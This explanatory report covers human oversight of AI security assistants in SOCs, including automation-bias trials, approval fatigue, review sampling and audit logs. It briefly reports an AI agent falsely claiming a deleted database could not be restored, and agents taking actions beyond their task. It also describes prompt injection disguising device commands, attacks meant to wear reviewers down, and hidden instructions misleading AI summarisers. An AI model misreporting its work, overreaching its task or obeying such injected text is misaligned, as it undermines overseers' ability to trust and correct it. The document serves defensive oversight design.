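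The word "solely" matters for an assistant inside a device management system because, if it also configured the computers that run a water supply, its maker could not easily claim that it served only cybersecurity. The high-risk list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so an employer that used the assistant's records to judge j.marsh's conduct at work could bring the system within the Act.

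European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Firing an employee over the assistant's assessment would have such an effect, but disconnecting their laptop for an afternoon probably would not. In the United States, private companies are free to ignore CISA's advice on second approvals.

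## How well do people check the assistant's work?

Requiring a person's approval protects an organisation only if that person notices when the assistant is wrong. Few studies have tested whether security staff do. Most studies of security staff measured how quickly they worked, or how well they did with help that was usually right. Microsoft ran many of these studies on its own products.

### What happens when security staff use AI

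The early studies covered assistants that answer questions, not agents that triage alerts unprompted. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using records of 95,522 security incidents. There was no significant difference in the first two months, but by the third, adopters were resolving incidents about 30% faster relative to the comparison group. The third-month figures are compatible with anything from almost no reduction in resolution time to a reduction of about half. The researchers acknowledge that adopters may also have hired more analysts at the same time. The study measured only time, so closing incidents carelessly would have improved the result.

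Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to adopt the assistant. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) gave 181 freelancers tasks in Intune and in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins, and let half of them use Copilot. The Copilot users scored 6.97 out of 11 on average, against 5.18 for the others, and needed about 30% less time for comparable accuracy. They still missed more than a third of the points. The tasks involved finding out why a login had failed or what a policy does, not recognising attacks. Bono and Xu also summarise an earlier Copilot trial on security incidents, in which quality rose by 35% for novices but only 7% for professionals.

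*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a later Microsoft trial of an agent that helps administrators write the rules for who may log in and under what conditions. Among 162 administrators, the agent raised accuracy by 48% and cut the time taken by 43%.

Two studies observed analysts at work. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, read 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, often what a command did. In only about 4% did they ask for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to verdicts, but the model had no access to the SOC's systems, so there was little point in asking it for a verdict. CSIRO's *AI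 cybersecurity study* announces a follow-up with two years of data.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that is closer to current products. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC for about 14 months and built the assistant, which searches logs and drafts a report. During the last four months, experienced analysts used it on live alerts and reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, based on their own estimates of how long manual work takes. The high rate of reuse could mean that the reports were right or that analysts had stopped checking them.

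| Study | Correctness | Speed | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono and colleagues, live incidents | No | Yes | Microsoft |
| Bono and Xu | Yes | Yes | Microsoft |
| Bono and colleagues, login rules | Yes | Yes | Microsoft |
| Singh and colleagues | No | No | CSIRO (Australia's science agency) and eSentire |
| Banstola and colleagues | No | Partly from analysts' estimates | University of South Florida and Cyber Florida |

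### When the assistant is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured both effects in 167 professional analysts, using emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

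Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group saw the verdict and explanation of Microsoft's triage agent, and a control group saw neither. A third group got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue. One was a false alarm. The other was a malicious email whose verdict he changed to "not malicious", with a plausible explanation adapted from a harmless email. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 1 in 20 of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts was wrong, and he paid participants more for being fast and accurate.

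| Agent's verdict | Analysts correct, verdict shown | Analysts correct, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% |
| Not malicious, and right | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Not malicious, but wrong | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw a wrong dismissal missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. The differences for malicious verdicts were not statistically significant, and the analysts who saw verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. They seem to have checked the agent's alarms carefully and checked less carefully when it reported that an email was harmless.

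Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has dismissed, because they mostly agree with it anyway. His figures also support having analysts review a small sample of dismissed emails with the agent's verdicts hidden. Suppose the agent catches 80 of 100 attacks. Analysts who review only those 80 confirm about 70. If they also read the dismissed emails, they find about 11 more with the verdicts showing, or about 17 more with the verdicts hidden. Hiding every verdict would lead to many false alarms, since the control group wrongly called 35% of the harmless emails malicious.

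The result also strengthens the suspicion that Elastic's 92% agreement between agents and analysts partly reflects deference to the AI.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did. Bono's participants, however, were professionals doing a familiar task for performance-based pay, so inexperience and indifference are unlikely to explain his result. But each participant saw only one wrong dismissal, and nobody outside Microsoft appears to have repeated the trial.

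### Do explanations help?

Bono's trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict, since analysts saw both or neither. It does show that explanations don't always prevent errors, because every planted verdict came with one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

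The most relevant experiment on security alerts is small. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 analysts and 12 graduate students to triage 16 simulated alerts each, with four styles of explanation. Participants were right 65% of the time with a bar showing the AI's confidence, 71% with two or three sentences of reasons, and 78% with a statement of what would have changed the verdict, though they took longer with that statement. Participants did best, at 82%, with a confidence bar and optional reasons, but the difference between 82% and 78% was not statistically significant. Novices sometimes accepted the plain-language reasons uncritically.

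Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did not test alerts without explanations or report how well people caught wrong recommendations. The experiment therefore shows that some explanations work better than others, but not that explanations help people catch errors.

For the finance laptop, a useful explanation would be: "If management software had started the command prompt, I would have considered an inventory script likely." An analyst can check the EDR records within seconds and see that Word started it. Banstola and colleagues similarly added screenshots of the pages their assistant had consulted, so that analysts could see the evidence themselves.

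### What juniors may stop learning

Junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by triaging routine alerts. A junior who triages 50 alerts a day sees about 11,000 a year, including many triggered by harmless macros and administrators' scripts. If an assistant closes 90% of them, the junior sees about 1,100, and a smaller share of those are ordinary.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One engineer welcomed a tool that answers juniors' questions, because seniors have more time if "the juniors ask the tool instead of us". A security chief said an AI system that writes training material had made it much faster to train new staff. But the practitioners also said they were worrying less about false alarms and more about attacks they might miss by relying too much on AI.

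None of these studies followed juniors for long enough to show whether their skills declined, but Bono's trial gives indirect reason for concern. Analysts with less than a year's experience found a larger share of the attacks than more experienced analysts, by 8 to 9 percentage points, probably because juniors triage more reported emails in their daily work. If so, recent practice matters more than years of service, and juniors lose that practice when an assistant takes over the work. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which people given fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least.

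*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. A SOC could have each junior investigate a few dismissed alerts per shift before seeing the assistant's verdict. This would maintain the juniors' skills and give the SOC an independent check on the assistant.

### Two minutes per request

An analyst who receives 240 approval requests in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, with no breaks or other work. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the analyst can complete 48, and the other 192 must wait or go through unread. The analysts in Bono's trial also spent about two minutes on each email. (The published table gives the times in seconds, but the totals make sense only in minutes.)

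People approve bad requests even when asked about each one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who reviewed an AI agent's actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 actions (40%) that went beyond the agent's task. Writing rules for the agent in advance did not help. In the initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who did not.

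Poorly written approval requests make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents that handle files. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information for an informed decision. Requests often showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

More time alone may not solve the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, notes that the evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A SOC should therefore make refusing a request as easy as approving it.

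Attackers could exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. An intruder who set off dozens of alerts could hide one dangerous approval request among many routine ones.

The best remedy is probably for the assistant to ask less often. Suppose 200 of the 240 requests are for collecting data or isolating a single laptop, which the assistant can safely do without asking. Dropping those leaves 40 requests, with 12 minutes for each.

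### A request for the finance laptop

On most days, the assistant would isolate FIN-LT-042 without asking. Suppose, however, that the SOC requires approval for finance laptops on the day salaries go out, because disconnecting the wrong one could then cost 20,000 instead of 2,000. A request might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate FIN-LT-042 from the network until a person releases it |
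| Affected | One laptop, used by j.marsh, who prepares payments |
| Evidence for an attack | At 14:07 Word started a command prompt, which ran the encoded command "whoami". The document came by email. No change ticket matches. About 1 in 6 alerts like this is an attack |
| Evidence against | The command only prints the user's name. A legitimate finance macro could do the same. No other device has raised a similar alert |
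| Not checked | Whether a security test is under way, whether j.marsh expected the document, and whether the laptop was sending network records |
| How to undo it | Release the laptop from the EDR console. It uses no web proxy or VPN that would prevent this |
| If nobody answers | The laptop stays connected and the alert stays open. After five minutes, the assistant phones the duty manager |
| Question for you | Is anyone preparing today's salaries on this laptop? |

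The analyst should decide based on the answer to the last question. If nobody is preparing salaries on the laptop, the analyst should approve the isolation. If somebody is, an attack is not likely enough to justify interrupting that work, so the analyst should leave the laptop connected and phone j.marsh at once. Answering the question also requires the analyst to check how the laptop is being used before clicking. *Trusting the Tool* reports that techniques that make people think before they accept an AI's answer have reduced over-reliance in other settings.

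The program that carries out the action should fill in the first two rows from the actual command. If the model wrote them, injected text could make a command to isolate 60 laptops look like a command to isolate one. Each piece of evidence should link to the original record.

### Checking dismissed alerts

Nobody receives a request when the assistant closes an alert by itself, so the SOC has to search for wrong dismissals. Suppose the assistant dismisses 1,000 alerts a day, 5 of which hide attacks, and an analyst re-examines 50 at random. Each hidden attack has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.95^5, or 77%, so the analyst has about a 23% chance of finding at least one. Over ten days, that chance rises to about 92%.

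Random review is therefore a good way to discover that the assistant misses attacks, but it does little to stop them. In those ten days, the assistant would dismiss 50 attacks and the analyst would find two or three of them.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst recognises every attack in the sample. The next table uses the detection rates from Bono's trial, although dismissed device alerts may be harder or easier to judge than emails.

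| Reviewer | Attacks recognised | Chance of finding one in a day | In ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 23% | 92% |
| Does not see the verdict | 83% | 19% | 88% |
| Sees the verdict | 54% | 13% | 75% |

Reviewers find more attacks when the assistant's verdict is hidden from them, and hiding it takes no extra work. Even so, a review that finds no attacks is weak evidence that the assistant misses few. If a perfect reviewer checked 500 dismissals and found no attacks, the assistant could still be missing up to 6 attacks a day, at 95% confidence.

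In **risk-weighted review**, the analyst concentrates on dismissals that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. These might include alerts that the assistant closed after a search that found nothing, alerts in which Word started the chain of programs, and alerts from administrators' laptops. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 dismissals are in these groups, and the analyst checks 40 of them and 10 of the other 900.

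| Choice of 50 alerts | Chance of finding an attack if 3 of the 5 are in the riskier group | If none are |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 23% | 23% |
| 40 riskier, 10 others | 79% | 5% |

How well risk-weighted review works depends heavily on whether the SOC has guessed correctly where the mistakes are. A SOC should use it to catch attacks but keep a random sample for measuring the false-negative rate. If it combines the two samples, it has to correct for the difference in coverage, because each riskier alert checked represents 2.5 alerts and each of the others represents 90.

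**Planted test alerts** have known answers, so the SOC can use them to test both the assistant and the reviewer. It can test the assistant by replaying an old attack under a new device name and seeing whether the assistant dismisses it. It can test the reviewer by attaching a false "harmless" verdict to a known attack and adding it to the day's 50 alerts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors like this. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted attacks, the SOC can estimate that they miss about a quarter of the real attacks they sample.

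Planted alerts cover only the attacks somebody thought to include, and the SOC must make sure that a test doesn't disconnect a real laptop. But planted alerts may help reviewers stay attentive, since an analyst who checks 50 dismissals a day would otherwise come across a hidden attack only about once every four days.

*SherAgent* (2026) describes ten experienced SOC practitioners who spot-check an AI system's investigations every day. Half reported that the system saved them more than 10 minutes per investigation, but that doesn't show how many errors they caught. Asking the model to check itself is not a substitute for human checks, because Tsegai and colleagues found that self-review introduced more wrong verdicts than it corrected. The reviewer should also have no stake in the result, since an analyst whose manager rewards a short queue has a reason not to reopen alerts.

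### What an audit log must record

Suppose somebody discovers three weeks later that the alert from FIN-LT-042 was a real attack and that the assistant had dismissed it. The SOC then needs to find out why, and which other alerts the same mistake affected. Its log should contain:

- the original alert and everything the assistant read, including notes from its memory;
- every search, with its exact query and time range, and whether it returned records, found nothing or failed;
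- the versions of the model, its instructions and the detection rule;
- the verdict, the stated confidence and the explanation;
- every command sent to a device or account, and the device's or system's response;
- who approved or refused each action, what the request showed them, which evidence they opened and how long they took;
- any later correction or reversal, with the reason.

Banstola and colleagues recorded much of this, including prompts, model responses, tool activity, evidence, prompt versions and times. Rajhans recommends also recording which explanations an analyst viewed before acting. If an analyst approves 240 requests in four seconds each without opening any evidence, the log will show that the analyst wasn't reviewing them. Managers should respond by reducing the number of requests. If they use the finding to rank analysts, the analysts may learn to wait a minute before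 approving each request, still without reviewing it.

The program that runs the searches and commands should write the log, because an assistant's own account can be wrong, as it was when Replit's agent claimed that nobody could restore the deleted database. The log should be on a separate system where neither the assistant nor the analysts can alter old entries. It will contain private emails and perhaps payroll data, so the organisation has to limit who can read it and how long it keeps the entries. The log also preserves any instructions an attacker hid in an email or document, and these could mislead an AI system that later summarises it.
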